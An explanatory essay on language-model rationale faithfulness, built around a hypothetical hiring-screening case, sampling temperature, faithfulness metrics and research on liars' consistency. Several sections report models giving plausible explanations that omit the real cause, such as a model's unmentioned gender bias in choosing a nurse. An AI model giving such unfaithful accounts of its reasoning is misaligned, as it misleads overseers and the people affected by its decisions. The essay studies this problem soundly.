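# Why consistent language-model rationales can still be unfaithful

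## Verdicts, rationales and the argument from consistency

A language model is a program that continues text. Organizations now also use language models to make or prepare decisions about which job applications go forward, which diagnosis fits a patient, or whether a contract follows the company's guidelines. The model outputs a verdict, such as "reject" or "diagnosis A", and often a rationale, which is text that gives a reason for the verdict. Even a convincing rationale may not give the real reason. People often check by asking again, and if the model gives the same reason every time, they tend to conclude that it is the real one.

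Researchers distinguish three properties of a rationale: consistency (the same reasons recur), plausibility (human readers find it convincing) and faithfulness (it accurately represents what produced the verdict). In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models as screeners on 210 resumes for 14 job roles and found that the models' decisions often diverged from their justifications. They note that their audit, which compared justifications with decisions and resumes, cannot establish whether an explanation represents the computation inside the model.

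In a hypothetical case, a company uses a language model to screen applications for a post as operations manager. One candidate has nine years in logistics, led a team of four for one of those years, and has a two-year gap in employment. A recruiter submits this application ten times with the same instructions. Each time, the model outputs "reject" and gives the reason as "limited leadership experience". That reason is sensible given the application, but the ten outputs don't show whether the leadership record influenced the rejection or whether the employment gap caused it.

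### How a model produces a verdict and a rationale

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the text so far (the instructions, the application and its own output) to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the output is complete. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) describe token selection as a random number draw among the most likely candidates and note that the same input may therefore produce different outputs.

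A run is one complete generation on a given input. Suppose that when a model generates its verdict, "reject" has a probability of 0.9 and "advance" 0.1. About one run in ten will then end in "advance", and the chance that ten runs all end in "reject" is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A rationale takes many more draws than a one-word verdict, so it has more ways to vary. The temperature setting controls how much the draws vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that hosted models return varying answers even at temperature 0, where the software should always choose the most likely token.

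A language model produces its verdict and its rationale by the same process. Once the software has drawn "reject", the model computes the probabilities for what comes next from a text that contains "reject", and "for limited leadership experience" is a likely continuation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give this as one of their reasons for doubt, because a model explains with the same process it uses to predict and, in their view, has no access to information about that process.

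Researchers call such text a self-explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) includes among its forms lists of the input words that supposedly mattered most, and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the verdict. The screening model could mark "led a team of four" as decisive, or state that five years of leadership would have brought an interview. The second statement is also just generated text, though it sounds like a test result, and nobody has run the model on the altered application.

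### Rationales written after the verdict and before it

A post-hoc rationale is generated after the verdict. For example, a model outputs "reject", someone asks why, and the model answers. The answer may still give the operative reason, meaning a factor that helped to produce the verdict, but the text itself came too late to affect the verdict.

A chain of thought comes before the verdict. The model writes out the job requirements, compares them with the application, and only then outputs "reject". It computes the probabilities for the verdict from text that includes those steps, so they can change the verdict. Developers now train many models to work this way. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* calls this text "reasoning tokens", which can make it sound special. The programmer Armin Ronacher objected in 2026 that it is ordinary text, which the model writes into a scratchpad before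 its final answer and which interfaces normally keep separate from what users see.

Reasoning written before a verdict may not affect it. A model may lean so heavily towards "reject" from the start that the intermediate steps make no difference. Agarwal and colleagues describe a test for this by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the chain of thought short and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. If it does, the reasoning looks post-hoc in effect, even though it came first.

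A rationale's label also doesn't show whether it was written before or after the verdict. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) used language models to judge whether other models' texts followed their instructions. The output format listed a "justification" before the yes-or-no answer, so a judge that fills in the fields in order writes the justification first, although the name suggests it comes afterwards. The opposite confusion could arise in the hiring case. A reasoning model might write a long chain of thought that the recruiter never sees, then "reject", then the short remark about leadership. That remark would be a post-hoc rationale, which may or may not condense the hidden reasoning.

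### The argument and its mirror image

Faced with ten identical rejections, the recruiter may reason like this:

1. The model gives the same reason each time.
2. An invented reason would vary.
3. So the reason is not an invented one.
4. A reason that is not invented is the one that produced the verdict.
5. So the recruiter can trust the explanation, and the verdict with it.

The first premise is an observation, and it is true here. The word "invented", though, can mean two things. If an invented reason is any reason that did not produce the verdict, premise 4 is true by definition and the argument depends on premise 2. If it is a reason with no basis in the application, premise 4 is a substantive claim. The candidate does have only one year of leadership experience, so that reason is not invented in the second sense, but it could still have played no part in the rejection.

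The conclusion also goes further than the rest of the argument could support. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, even a perfectly faithful rationale can accompany a bad verdict. Even if the model did reject the candidate because of their leadership record, the post may not have required more than a year of leadership experience.

The mirror argument starts from variation. Suppose all ten runs end in "reject", but five cite leadership, three cite a lack of budget responsibility and two cite the employment gap. The recruiter concludes that the model makes up its reasons as it goes along. This assumes that a real reason would appear in every run, which is a separate claim from the original argument's assumption that invented reasons would vary. Either assumption could be true without the other, and someone who accepts both is treating repetition as a complete test of whether a reason is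 real.

### Why the argument convinces people

People often apply this test to each other. A manager who gives everyone a different reason for a dismissal soon loses their trust. *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2013), a review of research on truth tellers and liars, reports that many people take consistency as a sign of truth and inconsistency as a sign of lying.

Consistency is a poor test of whether a suspect is lying. Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson interrogated the members of ten truth-telling pairs and ten lying pairs twice each about an alibi. They detected no difference in consistency over time between individual liars and individual truth tellers, and the lying pairs agreed with each other more than the honest pairs did. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) give the usual explanation in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies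 across Repeated Interviews*. Liars try to repeat one invented story because they want to look credible, while truth tellers describe what they remember, and their accounts change a little because memory is error-prone. The two groups therefore end up about equally inconsistent.

Interviewers can make consistency more informative by making repetition hard. In an earlier experiment that Masip and colleagues describe, 24 guilty and 24 innocent participants in a mock crime answered questions about an alibi, and a week later faced the same questions without warning, under pressure to reply quickly. Consistency alone was enough to classify 69% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Evasive answers were a better cue, with 87% classified correctly.

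Separate runs of a language model share no memory, so the model cannot rehearse its answer. It might therefore seem to meet those conditions without any effort by the interviewer, which makes the inference look safer for the screening model than for a suspect. But all ten runs use the same model and the same application, and that may be enough to produce the same sentence each time.

The rationale also reads well. Recruiters themselves write phrases like "limited leadership experience". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models are good at producing text that fits human patterns of reasoning partly because of their training on large amounts of human writing and partly because of their training on human feedback. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), observe that a model can look faithful to people just because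 it "keeps its story straight".

### Stability as a measure of quality

Some researchers include stability in their scores for explanations. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, developed a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model turns the factors behind each prediction into a narrative for clinicians, so it explains another model's output, not its own. The researchers' measures of explanation quality included "run-to-run stability", based on whether the same clinical factors came up when they generated the narrative 30 times. The stability score was 1.000, the maximum.

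That figure is less impressive than it looks. Ordinary code had already written the main factors into the prompt, which left the language model little room to drop any. The scoring is also lenient, because the formula takes the cosine similarity of two yes-or-no lists of factors, which for such lists runs from 0 to 1, then adds 1 and halves the result. Two narratives with no factor in common would still score 0.5. When a second language model rated the narratives for faithfulness, the average was 0.761.

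*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) scores seven models on six dimensions of reasoning quality, one of which is how similar the reasoning text is across three runs. It mentions causal faithfulness only as a possible later addition. A model can therefore raise its score by giving similar reasoning in each run, whatever its verdicts depend on.

Shergadwala, of the HR software company Workday, writes that regulated domains "require stability in both verdict and justification". In the experiments, the judge models' verdicts agreed in more than 99% of repeated runs, but the stability of their justifications fell as low as 19% on tasks such as counting words. Shergadwala takes low stability as a sign that the judge is hallucinating different evidence or shifting its rationale. This inference is close to the mirror argument. It is fair for word counts, since a text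 has only one length and a judge that reports 155 words in one run and 156 in the next is wrong at least once. It is weaker for questions such as whether feedback is constructive in tone, because two different justifications for "yes" can both be correct.

Researchers sometimes use "stable" to mean something other than repetition. *Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024) uses "stable explanations" to estimate how far to trust an answer, but it measures how strongly each sampled explanation supports that answer, giving more weight to explanations that follow from the question. Ten different explanations could therefore all count in the answer's favor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability as separate limitations of explanation techniques, but by instability they mean large changes in the explanation after small changes to the input.

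In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each, and had them name the clinical concepts behind their answers. They then deleted those concepts one at a time. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted, and the share tended to be lower where a model's answer was more consistent (a rank correlation of −0.466). Some of this is to be expected, because deleting one fact is less likely to change a firmly settled answer. The study also measured the consistency of the answers, while the cited concepts overlapped little from run to run, so the result is better evidence about consistent verdicts than about consistent rationales.

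Premises 2 and 4 of the recruiter's argument fail. A model can generate the same invented reason in every run, and a reason with a real basis in the application may have played no part in the rejection. The mirror argument fails because a real reason need not appear in every run.

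## Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness as three properties

A rationale is consistent if it agrees with other rationales or with the verdict beside it, plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the verdict. The recruiter can check consistency by running the model again and plausibility by reading the output, but needs a separate test for faithfulness.

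### Kinds of consistency

The word "consistency" covers three things:

- Consistency across runs is the kind the recruiter observed: the same input yields rationales that cite the same reasons each time.
- Consistency across cases means that the model applies a reason in the same way to similar cases. Suppose it rejects one candidate for having only a year of leadership experience and advances a similar candidate who has six months. It is then inconsistent across cases, even if it repeats both rationales perfectly.
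- Rationale-verdict consistency means that the rationale supports the verdict it accompanies. "Reject, because of an outstanding leadership record" lacks it.

Consistency between a rationale and its verdict is the easiest to achieve, because a model that outputs "reject" for any reason can then argue for rejection. Consistency across cases is harder, because the stated reason must also fit the model's verdicts on other applications.

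Even consistency across runs depends on what one compares. In their medical study, Bolla and colleagues measured how similar the reasoning texts from ten runs were in overall meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical, and how much the lists of cited concepts overlapped. One model, MiniMax, scored 0.88 for its texts and 0.06 for its concepts. Texts about the same patient can be very similar in overall meaning but cite different reasons. Concept overlap can also understate consistency if it counts "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as two reasons.

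Some researchers use "self-consistent" in a different sense. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to an explanation when the input words that influenced it also influenced the answer. This sense compares one answer with one explanation, and it is closer to faithfulness than to repetition.

### Convincing a reader and describing a process

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, tying faithfulness to the model's "true reasoning process". It warns against confusing the two, giving the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the program's real basis, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because a clumsy one would at least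 put the judge on guard.

Plausibility depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. Readers may also judge different things. A recruiter can judge whether "limited leadership experience" is a good reason to reject someone, or whether it is believable that the model rejected someone for that reason. Raters who score an explanation for factual accuracy and logic are mostly judging whether the reasons are good.

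People can't tell by reading whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to know, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations that a test would need for comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human-supplied correct answers to score faithfulness, because researchers should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

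Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so measuring whether they help does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would rely on the right answers more often and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the program reached its answers.

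By this argument, people shouldn't rate faithfulness, but they can still help test it. Researchers can show them an input and an explanation, ask them to predict the model's output, and then run the model. The score depends on whether their predictions match the model's output, not on whether they liked the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that leaves out part of the model's computation, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model. Researchers had been refuting one explanation method after another this way, often by relying on debatable assumptions, such as that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures that show when an explanation is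 faithful enough to use.

On their account, the degree of faithfulness can vary between models, tasks and regions of the input. The screening model's rationales might describe its decisions well for candidates with unbroken careers and badly for candidates with gaps. A single rationale can also be partly faithful, for example if the leadership record contributed a little to the rejection and the career gap a lot.

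### Causal and predictive readings of faithfulness

Nobody can observe a model's "true reasoning process" directly, so researchers use more testable definitions of faithfulness. Under the causal definition, a rationale is faithful if the factors it cites influenced the model's answer. Under the predictive definition, it is faithful if a reader can use it to predict what the model will do in related cases.

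Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, define the causal reading precisely. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. Its explanations often cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

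To turn such comparisons into a score, they use another language model to rewrite a question so that one concept, such as the candidates' genders, takes a different value. They then compare how the original model's answers are distributed before and after the change. The concept's causal effect is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, averaged over the alternative values. This quantity is 0 if the distributions are the same and grows as they separate. For the gender swap it comes to

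0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

Matton and colleagues then estimate how often the model's explanations imply that each concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between each concept's effect and this rate, across all the concepts in the question. Gender lowers the correlation in the nurse example because it has a sizable effect, but the explanations never imply that it mattered.

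The faithfulness score is calculated from a model's explanations over many runs, so a single rationale has no score. It measures whether explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, regardless of how often they mention them overall. If three concepts have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, explanations that mention them in 100%, 50% and 0% of runs get a correlation of 1. Explanations that mention them in 10%, 5% and 0% of runs also get a correlation of 1, although 90% of them leave out the concept with the largest effect.

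Under the causal reading, a rationale is unfaithful if it cites a factor that had no effect or omits one that did. Not every test can detect both failures. Bolla and colleagues deleted only the concepts that a model had cited, so they could detect cited concepts that had no effect but not influential ones that the model had omitted.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the predictive reading of faithfulness, judging an explanation by whether it helps readers predict the model's other answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains pork and people in Morocco seldom eat it. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation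 was sensible and accurate about Morocco, but it would lead readers to expect a yes to the second question.

Simulation precision is the share of related questions on which the model's answer matches what people infer from its explanation, excluding questions on which the explanation implies no answer. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80%, and precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or explained the answer afterwards. As a check, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%.

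High precision alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, since people may be able to guess the model's answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every model it tested improved other models' predictions.

A rationale can be faithful in the predictive sense but not the causal sense. Suppose most applicants with little leadership experience also have employment gaps, and the screening model responds only to the gaps. "Limited leadership experience" would then predict many of its verdicts without having caused any of them. The reverse can also happen, since "the leadership record counted against the candidate" could be true but too vague to predict the next verdict. A candidate who wants to contest a rejection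 needs causal faithfulness. A company that wants to know how the model will treat the next thousand applications may need only predictive faithfulness, as long as those applications resemble the ones it has tested.

### When accepted measures rank explanations in opposite order

The causal reading leaves open how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can reverse each other's rankings. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that select part of the input. Sufficiency is how much of the model's support for its output remains when only the selected part is kept. Comprehensiveness is how much of that support is lost when the selected part is deleted.

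Their proof uses an invented model with four input features. In the hiring case, these could be the employment gap, the leadership record, the lack of budget responsibility and the missing degree. When all four are present, the model's score for "reject" is 20. One rationale cites the leadership record and the lack of budget responsibility, and another cites the lack of budget responsibility and the missing degree.

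| Facts the rationale cites | Score with only those facts | Score without those facts |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, budget responsibility | 7 | 5 |
| Budget responsibility, degree | 6 | 1 |

The two measures favor different rationales, though neither contains an error. Sufficiency favors the rationale that cites leadership, because its two facts alone give a score of 7, while the other pair gives 6. Comprehensiveness favors the rationale that cites the degree, because deleting its facts lowers the score to 1, while deleting the other pair leaves it at 5.

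Infidelity, the third measure, is for explanations that give every fact a weight, and it measures how well the weights predict changes in the score. In the example, deleting the facts one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an explanation with exactly those weights does perfectly. But its two heaviest facts, the gap and the leadership record, do worse than both of the other pairs on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The measures give different results because the facts interact. The gap matters a great deal when the other facts are present, but very little when only the leadership record is.

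Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified as a requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but its form doesn't determine what it claims. "Rejected for limited leadership experience" could mean that the rejection depended on the leadership record, that the record alone was enough for rejection, or that it mattered more than any other factor. The proof covers explanations that weight or select input features, but a free-text sentence is at least as ambiguous.

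They suggest that how an explanation will be used should settle the question, and their test case is the notices that US lenders must send to people they turn down. These notices must state the "principal reasons" for the decision. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

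A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

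Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise concludes that no single measure is enough across all tasks. Sun also treats utility (whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal) as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

### The eight combinations

A set of rationales can have any combination of the three properties, which gives eight possibilities. In the versions of the hiring case below, the model rejects the candidate in all ten runs. The rationales are consistent if they agree across runs, plausible if the recruiter finds the cited reason a sensible one for rejecting the candidate, and faithful if the cited reason helped to produce the verdict.

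| Consistent | Plausible | Faithful | Reason in the ten rationales | What produced the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited leadership experience, in all ten | The leadership record |
| Yes | Yes | No | Limited leadership experience, in all ten | The employment gap |
| Yes | No | Yes | The application lists jobs oldest first, in all ten | The order of the jobs |
| Yes | No | No | The application lists jobs oldest first, in all ten | The employment gap |
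| No | Yes | Yes | Leadership in five, lack of budget responsibility in five | Both of these facts |
| No | Yes | No | Leadership in five, lack of budget responsibility in five | The employment gap |
| No | No | Yes | Order of the jobs in five, the candidate's email provider in five | Both of these details |
| No | No | No | Order of the jobs in five, the candidate's email provider in five | The employment gap |

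Every faithful version has an unfaithful counterpart with exactly the same ten rationales, and only running the model on a changed application could distinguish them. When two reasons both affect the decision, and some runs cite one while the rest cite the other, each rationale is only partly faithful because it omits a reason.

The order of the jobs is a faithful but implausible reason. A recruiter would probably dismiss it as a glitch, and a company that kept only plausible rationales would discard it. Yet it would be the model's most useful output, because it shows that the model rejects people over formatting.

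A rationale can be consistent, plausible and faithful and still give a bad reason. Suppose that all ten rationales cite the candidate's two-year employment gap, that the gap did cause the rejection, and that the recruiter finds this sensible. The rejection is still wrong if the candidate spent those years caring for a sick parent and the company's own policy is to disregard such gaps. The faithful rationale helps only by making the mistake visible.

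The experiments also don't support the idea that faithful explanations come with correct answers. Admoni and colleagues found that explanations matched answers almost equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8% of concepts) than when it was right (21.2%).

### Whether the properties rise and fall together

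Plausibility would be a useful stand-in for faithfulness if the two were correlated, and one early study suggests that they sometimes are. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) measured faithfulness using activation patching, which tests how much particular internal states of a model affect its output. They ran a model on a question, then on an altered question with a different correct answer. During the altered run, they replaced one internal state at a time with its counterpart from the original run and recorded how much this restored the probability of the original output. This gave a map of the states that mattered for the answer. They made a second map for the explanation and used the similarity of the two maps as a faithfulness score.

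Yeo and colleagues scored explanations from six versions of Google's Gemma 2, and the versions with more plausible explanations tended to have higher faithfulness scores. This is weak evidence for trusting a plausible rationale. Six models are a small sample, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge, and another language model, GPT-4o, rated the plausibility. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on both scores, so general ability may explain the link. The faithfulness score also doesn't take into account what the explanation says, so it can't detect an explanation that draws on the same internal states as the answer but describes their role wrongly.

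Chen and colleagues compared different explanations of the same question, which is closer to the recruiter's situation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one explanation before answering and one after, and people rated how plausible each was. The average correlation between plausibility and simulation precision was 0.012, or 0.021 when the researchers compared rankings.

Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain this. Their plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, and the usual statistical correction for that much noise would raise 0.012 only to about 0.02. The models in this experiment are old, but the result shows that people can prefer an explanation that is no better a guide to the model than the alternative. Yeo and colleagues' results may differ because they compared whole models, or because similarity between internal maps is not the same as successful prediction.

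Admoni and colleagues tried to train models to give explanations that better match their answers. For each question, they sampled five explanations of the model's answer and estimated how much each input word had influenced the answer and each explanation. They then trained the model to prefer the explanation whose influence estimates best matched the answer's over the one whose estimates matched worst. On a set of commonsense questions, the average match for one Llama model rose from 0.18 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

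Three people rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. Plausibility stayed about the same while the match improved, as one would expect if the two are separate. But the improvement was small, and the ratings were already close to the maximum. The researchers collected the ratings only to check that training had not made the explanations worse to read.

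The same study gives an example of the disagreement between measures that Shanklin and colleagues describe. Admoni and colleagues estimated the influence of words with two methods, and training on one did little to improve scores on the other. When both methods ranked the same five explanations, they agreed on the best one only about 20% of the time, as often as two random rankings would.

In the medical study, the model with the most consistent explanations was not the most faithful. The three models whose reasoning texts were most similar across runs had the three lowest shares of cited concepts that changed the answer when deleted, a measure of faithfulness. MiniMax, with a text similarity of 0.88, had a share of 13%, while DeepSeek-R1, whose texts varied most, at 0.66, had the highest share, 33%. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, and one of the three most consistent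 models only narrowly beat the next in text similarity.

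## What a repeated rationale is evidence of

The recruiter's argument works only if an invented reason would vary from run to run. But how much it varies depends partly on settings unrelated to why the model rejected the candidate.

### How temperature changes the odds of ten identical rationales

Suppose that the employment gap caused the rejection. The model has already generated "reject", and three reasons could come next: limited leadership experience, lack of budget responsibility and the missing degree. None of them affected the verdict. The model scores them 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. (Real models score tokens, not whole reasons, but a single draw among three options works the same way.)

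The software turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function. In the form that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives for a temperature T, the probability of reason i is

p(i) = exp(score(i) / T) / [exp(score(1) / T) + exp(score(2) / T) + exp(score(3) / T)]

At temperature 1, the leadership reason has probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48 + 1.65), or about 55%. Dividing the scores by a lower temperature spreads them further apart, so the top reason becomes more probable. The last column of the table is the leadership column raised to the tenth power.

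| Temperature | Leadership | Budget responsibility | Degree | All ten runs cite leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 94% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 makes ten identical rationales almost 200 times as likely. The rejection has the same cause in every row, because the model generated "reject" before it sampled any of these reasons.

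Other settings can have the same effect. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, also describes top-p sampling, which ranks the options and keeps only the most probable ones, up to a chosen total probability. With a total of 0.5, only the leadership reason would remain in this example, so every run would cite it, even at temperature 1.

A strong preference for one phrase is also enough to produce a repeated rationale. If the model scored the leadership reason at 6.0 instead of 2.0, about 98.5% of runs would cite it at temperature 1, and the chance that all ten runs cite it would be 86%.

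### A program that always prints the same reason

A screening program with no language model could reject everyone with an employment gap of more than a year and, after each rejection, print "limited leadership experience", a sentence that a developer typed in. The same application would get the same reason on every run, but the reason would be unfaithful because the program rejected the applicant for the employment gap.

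Running the first application again would never expose the unfaithful rationale, but trying other applications soon would, because a candidate with fifteen years as a director and a long illness would get the same explanation.

Researchers who design explanation methods often want low sensitivity, which means that an explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. This program is a limiting case of that property. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that naively minimizing sensitivity would yield "a constant and trivial explanation".

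However, stability and accuracy need not conflict. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposed the infidelity measure that Shanklin and colleagues later examined, and it scores sensitivity separately. It shows that smoothing an explanation, by averaging it over nearby inputs, can improve both scores when done in the right amount. Too much smoothing moves the explanation back towards a constant explanation.

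### How far ten matches should change the recruiter's mind

Ten matching rationales are evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that a faithful model repeats itself more than an unfaithful one. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Suppose the recruiter starts out thinking that the leadership rationale is as likely to be faithful as not. Suppose also that a faithful model would give the same reason in all ten runs with probability 0.9, and an unfaithful one with probability 0.8. After ten matches, the probability that the rationale is faithful is

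(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The ten runs have moved the recruiter from 50% to 53%.

The recruiter could instead edit the application so that the candidate has led a team for eight years, leave the employment gap in place, and run the model again. If the leadership record caused the rejection, the verdict would change to "advance" with a probability of, say, 0.9. If it didn't, the verdict might still change because the output is random, but only with probability 0.2. When the verdict does change, the probability of faithfulness becomes

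(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

A faithful model passes either check with the same probability, 0.9. The second check is more informative because an unfaithful model seldom passes it.

If invented reasons varied, the 0.8 in the first calculation should be close to zero. This is true at temperature 1, where the invented reason in the table has only a 0.2% chance of appearing ten times in a row, so ten matches would be strong evidence against that kind of invention. At temperature 0.2 the chance is 45%, and ten matches would raise the recruiter's 50% only to 67%. If the model strongly prefers the phrase, as in the example with a score of 6.0, ten matches would raise it only to 51%. The recruiter doesn't know which of these cases applies.

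Adding more runs may not help much. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that all faithful models and four in five unfaithful ones give the same rationale every time. Enough runs would expose the remaining fifth of unfaithful models, but further matches could not raise the probability that a model is faithful above 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%.

### Reliability and validity

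Psychologists draw a similar distinction between two qualities of a test. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result when someone takes it again, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Classical test theory treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from their true scores:

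reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

One common measure of validity is the correlation between the scores and the thing that the test should measure. Random error doesn't correlate with anything, so it dilutes this correlation:

validity = (correlation of true scores with the thing of interest) × √reliability

No correlation is greater than 1, so validity can be at most the square root of reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can't have a validity above 0.7. For a perfectly reliable test the limit is 1, so its validity could be anything, including zero. For example, counting the letters in candidates' surnames gives the same result every time but has no value as a test of leadership.

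The formula limits validity when reliability is low, so it lends some support to the opposite argument, that varying rationales show the model invents them. If the cited reasons vary at random, they can't closely track the reason behind the verdict. But the formula assumes that each case has one fixed true value and that any departure from it is error. Ten thermometer readings taken at different hours may differ because the weather changed. Rationales may likewise differ because the model decided for different reasons in different runs, or because one verdict had several true reasons.

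Reliability also describes scores for many people, so ten identical rationales for a single candidate don't measure it. For the program with the fixed sentence, the reliability formula would divide zero by zero, because the output is the same for every candidate.

### Liars who repeat and truth tellers who reconstruct

Research on human testimony has measured how often honest and dishonest sources repeat themselves. Psychologists usually explain why liars seem consistent with the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, add that lying groups prefer to keep their story simple, because a short, vague alibi gives them fewer chances to contradict each other.

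In *The devil is in the detail*, Hudson, Vrij and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 160 people. The 87 truth tellers watched a six-and-a-half-minute nature documentary. The 73 liars stole a USB stick and received a one-page summary of the documentary to use as an alibi. Interviewers asked everyone to describe the film, left them alone for three minutes, and then asked again. In the second interview, half had to describe the film in reverse order, and about half faced a new interviewer.

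Liars and truth tellers didn't differ significantly in how many details they repeated or left out. Truth tellers added more details the second time, so liars were slightly more consistent overall. Neither the reverse order nor the change of interviewer made it possible to tell the groups apart by their consistency. Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) had also found in *Partners in crime* that truth tellers added more details than liars when they told their alibi again.

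However, the liars in the newer experiment had an easy task. They worked from a written summary, and the second interview came while the first was still fresh in their minds. Many may also have known the style of the presenter, David Attenborough.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and distinguishes four kinds of consistency. It gives the difference between liars and truth tellers in standard deviations:

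| What the researchers compared | How much less consistent liars were |
|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22, a small and fragile difference |
| One person's statements on different occasions | 0.05, no significant difference |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39, inconclusive |
| A person's statements and outside evidence | 1.38, a large difference |

The second row is closest to the recruiter's ten runs. Its data were almost ten times as likely if liars and truth tellers are equally consistent as if they differ. A repeated story is therefore about equally probable from either, and should hardly change an interviewer's mind. The combined evidence in the third row doesn't settle whether lying pairs generally agree with each other more than honest pairs do, so it would be a mistake to rely on the small experiment in which they did.

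Comparing a suspect's story with outside evidence works much better, especially when interviewers disclose the evidence late or bit by bit. The recruiter's counterfactual check is similar because it also compares an account with something its source didn't write.

Interviewers can also ask questions that liars haven't prepared for. In one experiment that Vernham and colleagues describe, members of lying pairs agreed with each other less than members of honest pairs did, but only on unexpected questions, such as where things were in a room. Judging pairs by their agreement on these questions gave the right answer in 60% to 80% of cases.

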